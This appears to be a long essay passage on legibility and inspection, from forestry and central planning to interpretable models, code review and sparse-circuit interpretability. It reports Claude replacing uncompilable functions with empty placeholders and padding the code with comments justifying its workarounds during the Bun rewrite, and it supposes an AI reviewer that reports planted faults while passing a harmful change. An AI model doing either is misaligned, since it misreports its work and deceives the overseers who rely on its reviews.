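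*Cameralist Writing in the Mirror of Practice* (Warde, 2018) suggests that the officials who wrote most about managing states may have been the least typical of those who ran them. If so, a history based on forestry manuals would exaggerate how closely people followed them. But *Debating the Future Prospects of Resource Supply* (Lotz, 2016) supports an important part of Scott's argument, that forest scientists turned local knowledge into standard methods and traditional uses such as grazing became illegal.

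The evidence for falling harvests is weaker than Scott implies. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of the decline in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes* adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. Scott also used *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst results of simplification, but Germans in the 1980s used it mainly for damage they blamed on air pollution. In the Ore Mountains, on Saxony's border, pollution led to the death of more than 40,000 hectares of forest in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains*.

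Elsewhere, the results depended on how foresters treated the soil. In South Australia, the second crop of pine grew about 30% less than the first. Foresters had burned the debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter, and weeds had spread. Once they kept the debris, controlled the weeds and planted better stock, later crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, Evans followed three crops of pine on the same land without fertiliser. Over most of the forest, the third crop produced 11% more wood than the second, though some of its trees may have been genetically better. On poorer soils, which covered 13% of the area, yields fell after the first crop and then stopped falling. Chinese fir did much worse. Its yield fell about 10% between the first and second crops and up to another 40% by the third. Chinese researchers blamed burning and erosion, not the tree itself.

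These plantations had lost something nobody had recorded, but in South Australia it was organic matter, which foresters could restore without bringing back a mixed forest. Records of successive crops are scarce and come mostly from places where people already suspected trouble, so they may overstate how common declines are.

Other records may make plantations look too safe. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) analysed 36 spruce and 22 beech plots, each with trees of a single species and age. Spruce stands were adding wood about 10% faster in 2000 than in 1960, and beech stands 30% faster, probably because of warmer weather, longer growing seasons and more nitrogen. But the study left out plots that storms or bark beetles had damaged, so it shows that single-species stands can grow well for a long time, but not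 how often they fail.

### Pests and yields in mixed forests

In *Tree Diversity and Forest Resistance to Insect Pests*, Jactel, Moreira and Castagneyrol (2021) combined more than 600 comparisons and found that insects did less damage on average in mixed stands than in single-species ones. Mixing mainly reduced damage by insects that specialise in a few kinds of tree, and it helped most when the trees were distantly related. An insect that eats only spruce has more trouble finding food among beeches than one that eats both.

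Individual studies roughly fit this pattern. In 208 mature plots across Europe, Guyot, Castagneyrol and colleagues (2016) found less insect damage to broadleaved trees where more species grew (*Tree diversity reduces pest damage in mature forests across Europe*). In a younger British experiment, Field, Schönrogge and colleagues (2019) report that mixing species had inconsistent effects on insects and disease in oaks (*Individual tree traits shape insect and disease damage on oak*). Disease also depends on which species are mixed. According to *Replacing monocultures with mixed-species stands*, adding pine to a spruce forest often reduces damage from a destructive root fungus, but there is less evidence that adding birch does.

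Mixing tree species does not usually reduce the harvest by much. *Positive biodiversity–productivity relationships in forests* (Jactel et al., 2018) analysed 126 comparisons of mixed and pure stands on the same sites. The mixtures produced 15% more than the average of their species grown alone, and not significantly less than the best of them. But a forester may get more wood from a single species if it grows much faster than the others. If spruce yields 12 cubic metres per hectare a year and beech yields 6, a mixture that produces 15% more than their average yields 10.35, which is less than spruce alone.

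Spruce's advantage lasts only as long as the trees survive. Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) used satellite images to estimate that Germany lost tree cover on about 501,000 hectares between January 2018 and April 2021, nearly 5% of its forest. Drought and bark beetles were major causes, and conifers suffered most. Much of the spruce was growing in lowlands too warm and dry for it, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from planting a single species. Still, Scott's argument gives reason to expect this kind of failure, which average growth rates don't measure. Scott was probably wrong that planting one species generally ruins later harvests, but right that it makes large losses more likely.

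### The cost of suppressing variation

Managers can also weaken a system by making its behaviour more regular, as the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996). An agency first suppresses a troublesome variation, such as floods, fires or insect outbreaks. People then build homes and industries that depend on this success, and the agency concentrates on doing the same thing more cheaply and stops monitoring the wider system. Meanwhile the system becomes less able to absorb a shock, so the next failure of control does more damage. Holling and Meffe advised managers to preserve the natural range of variation where possible.

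If dead wood and litter build up in a forest at one tonne per hectare a year, and a fire burns all of it every ten years, each fire burns 10 tonnes per hectare. If firefighters put out three fires in a row but fail to stop the fourth, that fire burns 40 tonnes per hectare. By an old rule of thumb in Australian forestry, a fire's intensity rises with the square of the amount of fuel, so this fire would be 16 times as intense as the usual ones. The total fuel burned over the 40 years is the same in both cases. In practice, litter also decays, which limits the build-up.

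From 1935 the US Forest Service tried to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. In dry pine forests that used to burn lightly every few years, this let fuel build up. But *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) found that fires in California's shrublands had not grown larger since 1910, and that large fires did not depend on old fuel. Holling and Meffe's mechanism applies where a shortage of fuel used to limit fires, and much less where strong winds can drive fire through young and old vegetation alike.

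The Monte Pisano in Tuscany shows how officials can overlook safety work. *Wildfires as legacies of agropastoral abandonment* describes how the state banned burning there in 1571 to protect timber for its navy. Villagers had burned brambles, stubble and leaves and raked up litter, which left less fuel for wildfires. Because officials were hostile to burning, little research recorded where and why villagers did it. As these practices died out, the land became more prone to fire. Yet raking also takes nutrients from the soil, and FAO lists the end of raking as one reason European forests now grow faster. A forester who measured only growth would have had good reason to ban raking, and could not have seen that it also removed fuel for wildfires.

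### Prices and central plans

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Scott disclaimed any affinity with Hayek, as the introduction to *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* notes, but both stressed knowledge that never reaches a central office. Hayek's examples include a shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half-empty. A planner could not collect millions of such facts before they went out of date.

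Prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, so a cannery uses less of it or switches to another material, though its managers may never hear about the mine. The price is a very simple signal, but it works because people who know their own circumstances decide how to respond. Prices also leave out harm to anyone outside the sale. The sulphur that damaged the Ore Mountains came largely from coal burned in planned economies, but a market price for electricity would not have accounted for the dead trees either.

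Staller (1964), in *Fluctuations in Economic Activity*, found that output fluctuated at least as much in the planned economies of communist countries as in Western market economies between 1950 and 1960, even though a planner can keep factories running when demand falls. That comparison covers only one decade. In the early 1930s, Soviet industry kept growing while American output collapsed, but millions of Soviet citizens starved in those same years.

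The worst economic collapses had very different effects. American output fell by about 26% between 1929 and 1933, yet life expectancy rose, as Tapia Granados and Diez Roux showed in *Life and death during the Great Depression* (2009). Chinese output fell by about 27% in 1961, by official figures, during a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. China was much poorer, which made any fall in output more dangerous but does not explain why more people died in regions that produced more food per person.

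Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) documented this pattern in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* and traced it to the way the state took grain from farmers. It set quotas from expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when harvests fell short. A hypothetical example with two regions of equal population shows the effect:

| | Fertile region | Poorer region |
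|---|---|---|
| Food that residents need | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 90 | 15 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 170 | 102 |
| Food left after the quota | 80 | 87 |

The two regions together grow 272 units and need only 200, but people in both go hungry, and those in the fertile region are worse off. Farmers and local officials could see the shortage, but the quotas depended on a forecast.

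Markets have not always prevented famine either. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal in 1943 had only slightly less food than usual. Rising prices put food out of reach of labourers whose wages had not kept up, and two to three million people died under British rule. Prices reflected what people could pay for, which differed from what they needed. Starving people could not vote out either China's planners or Bengal's colonial rulers. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) interprets Scott's argument as a case against authoritarian power, not against science or modern life. The famines support that interpretation better than they support a general case for markets.

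Abolishing central plans also caused a collapse, with Russian output falling by roughly 40% in the 1990s. In *Disorganization* (1997), Blanchard and Kremer argued that part of the fall across the former Soviet bloc came from broken links between firms. Many factories had depended on a single supplier, and once the plan no longer held these relationships together, one firm's withdrawal could stop a whole chain of production. Output fell most for goods that needed many different inputs. Reformers who replaced a plan with a market could therefore destroy connections they had not mapped.

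### Legibility that made people safer

States have also prevented many deaths by making societies more legible. Early smallpox campaigns relied on vaccinating nearly everyone. Health workers later concentrated on finding each case and vaccinating the people around it, which required prompt reports from villages that no health office had kept track of. These reports made the disease legible without requiring villagers to live differently. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977.

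Land registers can also record what already exists. In Ethiopia, village committees registered the plots farmers were using instead of drawing new ones. *Impacts of Land Certification on Tenure Security, Investment, and Land Market Participation* (Deininger, Ali and Alemu, 2011) found that the programme made farmers more secure on their land and more willing to invest in it. But whoever controls a register can use it for their own purposes. The Dutch population registers recorded religion, which helped the German occupiers find Jews to deport.

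Building codes go further because they change the buildings. In 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, while one of magnitude 8.8 killed about 500 in Chile, though it released about 500 times as much energy. Chile had enforced strict rules for earthquake-resistant construction, but it was also far richer, and Haiti's earthquake struck close to its crowded capital. Bank supervision is similar. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. In 1934 the government began insuring deposits and examining the banks it insured, and nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance gave depositors less reason to run, though the weakest banks had also already closed and the economy was recovering.

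Rebuilding was less risky under Chile's codes than in the spruce plantations because engineers understood fairly well how a frame carries a load, and earthquakes soon exposed their mistakes. The codes also set minimum standards and left most of the design to the builder, whereas the foresters tried to specify the whole forest.

### Finding out what the unrecorded parts do

Before removing part of a system to make it more legible, managers should ask whether failures would become more frequent, larger or harder to recover from without that part. Many unrecorded parts do nothing to prevent or limit failures. Some are waste, and some protect the people who run them while harming everyone else. An old practice may have survived only because nothing has yet tested it, so its age alone does not show that it is useful.

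The easiest step is to ask the people who use or maintain the part. In *The Thing* (1929), the writer G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to remove a fence across a road until they knew why someone had put it there. Villagers on the Monte Pisano could have explained why they burned brambles. But asking fails when nobody designed or understands the part, as with fungi in forest soil. Managers can then compare places with and without the part, as Guyot and colleagues did with their 208 plots, although such places often differ in other ways.

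A trial gives better evidence of whether a part is needed if managers remove it from a few randomly chosen places and leave the rest alone. The trial also has to last long enough for the slowest important effect to appear, which could take a century in a spruce forest. It can also miss rare shocks. Suppose a part matters only in a storm that has a 2% chance of striking each year. If managers remove the part from ten plots and watch them for five years, they have 50 plot-years of data. If storms hit each plot independently, the chance of seeing none is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. But if every storm hits all ten plots at once, the chance is 0.98⁵, or 90%. Adding nearby plots would hardly help, and a trial without trouble would show very little about whether the part can be safely removed.

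Managers can sometimes create the shock themselves. Ecologists have covered plots to simulate drought, and engineers at Netflix wrote a program that switches off working servers at random to check that the service keeps running. Before managers remove a person's job from a system, they can record every time that person steps in.

If doubt remains about a part, the expected yearly loss from removing it is roughly *qpL*, where *q* is the probability that the part prevents a given failure, *p* is the yearly chance of that failure without it, and *L* is the cost of the failure. Suppose a company spends £1,000 a year on a manual check that nobody can explain. If there is a 10% chance that the check prevents a £1 million failure that would otherwise happen once in 50 years, removing it costs 0.1 × 0.02 × £1,000,000, or £2,000 a year on average. That is more than the company spends on the check,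 so it should keep the check until it knows more.

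## Whether readable systems help people catch errors

A manual check is worth £1,000 a year only if the person doing it would catch the failure. Likewise, a readable system prevents harm only if someone looks at it, understands it, notices the error, and has the power and time to act.

Suppose people look at the parts that contain 90% of a system's errors, understand 80% of what they look at, notice half of the errors in what they understand, and fix 90% of those. They fix 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%, of all the errors. A clearer design that they understood completely would raise this to about 40%. But if the clearer design also showed them more detail, and they noticed only 40% of the errors as a result, the share would fall back to about 32%.

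### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one set of records, a neural network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

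A less accurate method learned if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from people who needed it.

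More testing on similar records would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care and the rule made the predictions more accurate. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to doubt it. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

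Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up separate contributions from 46 facts, such as age or blood pressure, and from ten pairs of facts, and shows each contribution as a graph. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression or two opaque methods. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors can delete or redraw such a graph without retraining the rest of the model.

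The 1990s rules did not include chest pain. Caruana said in a talk, summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old neural network had probably learned the misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew. Reading one model can therefore reveal only some of the misleading patterns that another model has learned from the same data.

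A person reading the model also has to know what it is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

All four steps worked in this case. The researchers looked for problems before any patient depended on the model, understood the rules, recognised the error, and could refuse to use the network. But the evidence comes from past records, so it cannot show how many lives the repaired model would save.

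### Experiments on transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on people who use a model to make one decision after another. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used only those two facts for some people and all eight for others.

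In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve more. The last two were odd one-bedroom flats, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model valued bathrooms without regard to the number of bedrooms, so it priced both flats far too high. The two extra bathrooms in the three-bathroom flat added $700,000 to the model's price.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following it would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who did not. On the two-bathroom flat, which had a real sale price, they also made larger errors, and people with no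 model did better than people with one.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a red message that pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse on the odd flats, as before, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown. The most likely explanation is that the formula drew attention away from the flat.

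The participants were members of the public, paid a small amount to use a single formula. The researchers benefited more from being able to read it. They saw that it added a large sum for each bathroom and used this to design flats it would misprice. Like Caruana and colleagues, they were looking for weaknesses in the model, while their participants were pricing flats. Legibility seems to help more when someone audits a model before use than when people are expected to catch its mistakes as they work.

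Professionals can have the same difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, for example one biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone over a certain age, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction, which were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, it still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two falls could easily be chance.

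Explanations in plain language can make errors more persuasive. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or self-contradictory explanations. Unlike an explanation alone, a source gives the reader something to check outside the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

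### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Most of the explanations in these later studies accompanied opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should replace such models with ones they can read directly when a decision can seriously harm someone.

Rudin's main objection is that the explanation comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user cannot tell which. An imitation can also reach the same answers in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a formula that approximated COMPAS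 and included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes when they enter the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks had an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, about 73% of defendants' files would contain at least one error. Rudin and her colleagues found that three rules based only on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. If clerks had to enter only those two facts, about 2% of files would contain an error.

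Rudin argues that choosing readable models, as she proposes, does not usually mean giving up accuracy. Her argument relies on the Rashomon set. If the best model in some class has an error of *L*, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most *L* + *ε*, where *ε* is a margin too small to matter. When this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read.

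Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the reasoning in two steps. First, a complicated curve usually has a smoother curve near it that makes almost the same predictions, so a set of good models large enough to include a good model's neighbours also includes some simpler ones. Second, randomness in outcomes makes the set larger, a step that Semenova, Chen and colleagues developed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). When outcomes depend heavily on chance, complicated models fit the noise and predict badly. Analysts therefore use only simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

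Suppose nobody can predict new arrests with more than 70% accuracy, because the rest depends on chance events. If a model with 70% accuracy is tested on samples of 1,000 cases, its measured accuracy will typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points from one sample to another. An analyst has little reason to prefer a complicated model that scores 70.5% to three rules that score 70%.

The argument does not guarantee that a readable model exists for a particular problem, so the only way to find out is to try building one. The evidence is fairly good for tabular data with noisy outcomes. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a single decision tree about five questions deep often performs as well as boosted trees, which combine many trees. The pneumonia results also fit. In work on New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that methods differed by at most 1% in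 accuracy, while reading the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more than that.

Finding a suitable readable model can take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Additive models like Caruana's and methods that search for a short formula usually did best at predicting numbers. No method consistently did best at choosing between two categories, and a dataset's properties gave little help in choosing a method for that task. Methods that kept the model very small took much longer to train.

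Results from newer opaque models count somewhat against Rudin's claim. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested networks already trained, mostly on artificial tables. Across 14 sets of loans, the best network, TabPFN-3, ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best boosted trees. Its lead over logistic regression was larger, at 78.3% to 71.6% on six large sets with the share of defaults cut to 15%. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for such networks, reports that they typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy.

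Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, so their study does not show how much of the gap a better readable model would close. The readable model they did test, logistic regression, predicted the average default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. That error matters to a bank, but banks can correct it in a separate step if they check for it.

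Rudin's claim is much less secure for images, speech and ordinary text. Whether a photograph contains a chair is hardly a matter of chance, so the noise argument does not apply, and Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate such problems. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports image-recognition networks that match the accuracy of ordinary ones while classifying images partly by comparing them with known examples, which makes that part of the computation readable. Nobody has built a language model that people can read from end to end and that competes with opaque ones.

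When many models perform equally well, people can also conclude less from reading one of them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that equally accurate additive models can show contradictory patterns. Models that used very few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. A reader who sees a smooth, plausible graph learns how that model will behave, but may not learn how the disease or the loan market does. For high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, Rudin's advice still seems right as a starting point. An organisation should have to show that an opaque model performs well enough to justify using one that people can't read.

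### Readable code and its readers

Programmers have much more experience of inspection, because most software companies ask a second person to read each change before accepting it. This review improves software, but it misses a lot. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) found that, in three large projects, the parts with little review tended to have more defects after release. But *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) reports that about three-quarters of the problems reviewers find concern how easy the code will be to maintain, not what it does.

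Security flaws are harder to spot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and about a fifth of the developers found none. Developers with more years of experience did no better. All of them knew to look for security flaws, while people reviewing everyday changes often aren't looking for them.

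Anyone may read the code of open-source software, but that permission doesn't give people the time or a reason to do so. The programmer Eric Raymond's claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" applies only when enough people actually read the code. Heartbleed, a missing check that let strangers read a web server's memory, stayed in the encryption library OpenSSL for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but it had about one full-time developer. Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command program, lasted 25 years.

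People who read the code may still misunderstand it. In 2006 a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a checking tool had flagged them. He had first asked on the developers' mailing list, and nobody objected. One of the lines supplied nearly all the randomness for encryption keys, so for almost two years Debian computers generated keys that attackers could guess.

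Openness can still help after something has gone wrong. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the compression library xz. A contributor had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, then hidden it in what looked like test data. Strange behaviour revealed the attack, but Freund could find its source within days because he could examine the library.

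Attackers can read legible systems too. When a project publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the fix. In March 2017 the makers of the web framework Apache Struts published a fix for a serious flaw. The credit bureau Equifax had time to apply it but did not do so everywhere, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people.

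Saltzer and Schroeder, who recommended small designs for security software, also advised designers not to rely on keeping a design secret. Secrets leak, and a published design lets friendly readers find its flaws. Publishing works for encryption because the user can still keep the key private. It works less well for a predictive formula that people can exploit once they know it. If a lender valued homes with the formula from the New York experiment, an owner could spend $50,000 on a second bathroom and raise the valuation by $350,000. Publishing a system makes it safer only if friendly readers find its weaknesses and deliver fixes before hostile readers exploit them.

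### Code that nobody will read in full

AI has made the first step, looking, much harder for people to complete. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under Sumner's supervision, and after 11 days the project accepted a change that added 1,009,272 lines. The code soon went into everyday use, and Willison (2026) found a version of it inside Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer.

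*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) recommended that reviewers read no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need just over 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read the change. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a reviewer more than two and a half hours to read.

Sumner instead read the translation guide, much of the code alongside the original, and the output of the AI agents. Reading a sample is likely to reveal a mistake that Claude keeps making, even though it will probably miss a single fault. Someone who reads a random 2% of the code has a 2% chance of seeing any particular faulty line. If the same mistake occurs in 100 scattered places, they have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of seeing it at least once. Sumner found, for example, that Claude was replacing functions that would not compile with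 empty placeholders and adding long comments to justify its workarounds. He changed the instructions to reject such code, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the code passed memory to another library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The compiler had accepted this code, but a reviewer caught the error.

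Other faults got through the AI reviewers, Sumner's own reading and a test suite that makes about a million checks. The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. One of these faults came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line always updated a record and then checked the result. In Rust, the compiler left the whole line, including the update, out of the version that users receive. Keeping the new code close to the old helped Bun's programmers understand it, but in this case the similarity made a faulty line look correct.

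Sumner fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Users may find more faults, but this is still a good record for a change of that size. It depended on an existing test suite and an old program that showed what the new one should do, neither of which a team has when it asks AI for an entirely new program.

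Another AI can do the inspecting, because whether a system is legible depends on who inspects it. But people then need evidence of how well that AI finds faults. They can plant known faults and count how many it finds, or they can compare two inspectors. Suppose one inspector finds 40 faults in a program, the other finds 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. If the inspectors work independently, the program has about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 faults. Together they have found 46 different faults, so about four remain.

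Two copies of the same model probably don't work independently. Like the students who wrote separate programs for Knight and Leveson, they may both miss the same difficult cases, and they will tend to find the same easy ones. If the two reviewers had 29 faults in common instead of 24, the formula would give a total of about 41, which is how many they would have found between them. The estimated number remaining would then be about zero, even if both had missed a dozen others. Using reviewers from different developers should help, as should methods that don't depend on reading, such as tests and, where someone can write a specification, machine-checked proof.

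Tests with planted faults also measure only what a reviewer can find when it is trying. An AI reviewer that had a reason to let a harmful change through could report every planted fault but not that change. To rule this out, people would need to know something about the reviewer's aims, which they can't learn from its reviews alone.

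## AI models that can be inspected

To find out what an AI model is aiming at, people need evidence about how it reaches its decisions. Developers can get this evidence by training a model that is simple enough inside for people to read, by studying an ordinary model after training it, or by having the model work through problems in readable text before it acts. Language models need their own methods because Rudin's readable models are for tables of data and formal verification cannot yet handle such large networks.

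A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates. In each layer, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer also has many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own weights, which are parameters set in training, and adds up the results. The total determines how strongly the neuron responds. The neuron then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the list, scaled by that response. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can react to almost every number in the list.

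### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the standard design for language models, in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections. Such a network has many parts but few interactions for its size.

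The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program, and looked for the part of the model that did each task. They froze as many components as possible at their average activity, so that they carried no information about the task. The smallest set of unfrozen components that still did the task well, together with its connections, is the circuit for that task. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

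One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. The copied signal makes the matching mark more likely.

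The whole circuit has 12 components and nine connections. It still works when everything else is frozen, and the model fails at the task without it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model closes two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. The same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict a failure of the complete model, which is good evidence that they understood it.

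Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these quickly became complicated. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and those of the bracket circuit have 283.

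The method for finding circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. Drori then replaced "he" and "she" in one task with nonsense answers, so that the model had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 components, compared with about ten for the real task. A search through so many combinations can apparently assemble a circuit that the model never used.

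In a further test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% there. Drori attributes this to the search method rather than to sparse training. The bracket result is better supported because the full model also made the predicted mistake.

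In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time. They removed a weight, had a language model describe the passages where this changed the predictions, and then put the weight back only in passages that fitted the description. A weight passed if this repaired most of the damage and putting it back everywhere else repaired little. On new text, 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore helps a great deal, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have no short description that passes.

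Limiting how many neurons respond at once may take less compute than limiting how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only the few strongest neurons in each layer respond to a token (8 of 8,192 in their main model). They had another AI model describe what made a neuron respond, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one.

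Across 35 models, prediction error was roughly proportional to *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015, where *M* is the width of the layers. By this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. That is a small drawback if it holds for larger models, but the models tested had only five layers and covered a very limited subject.

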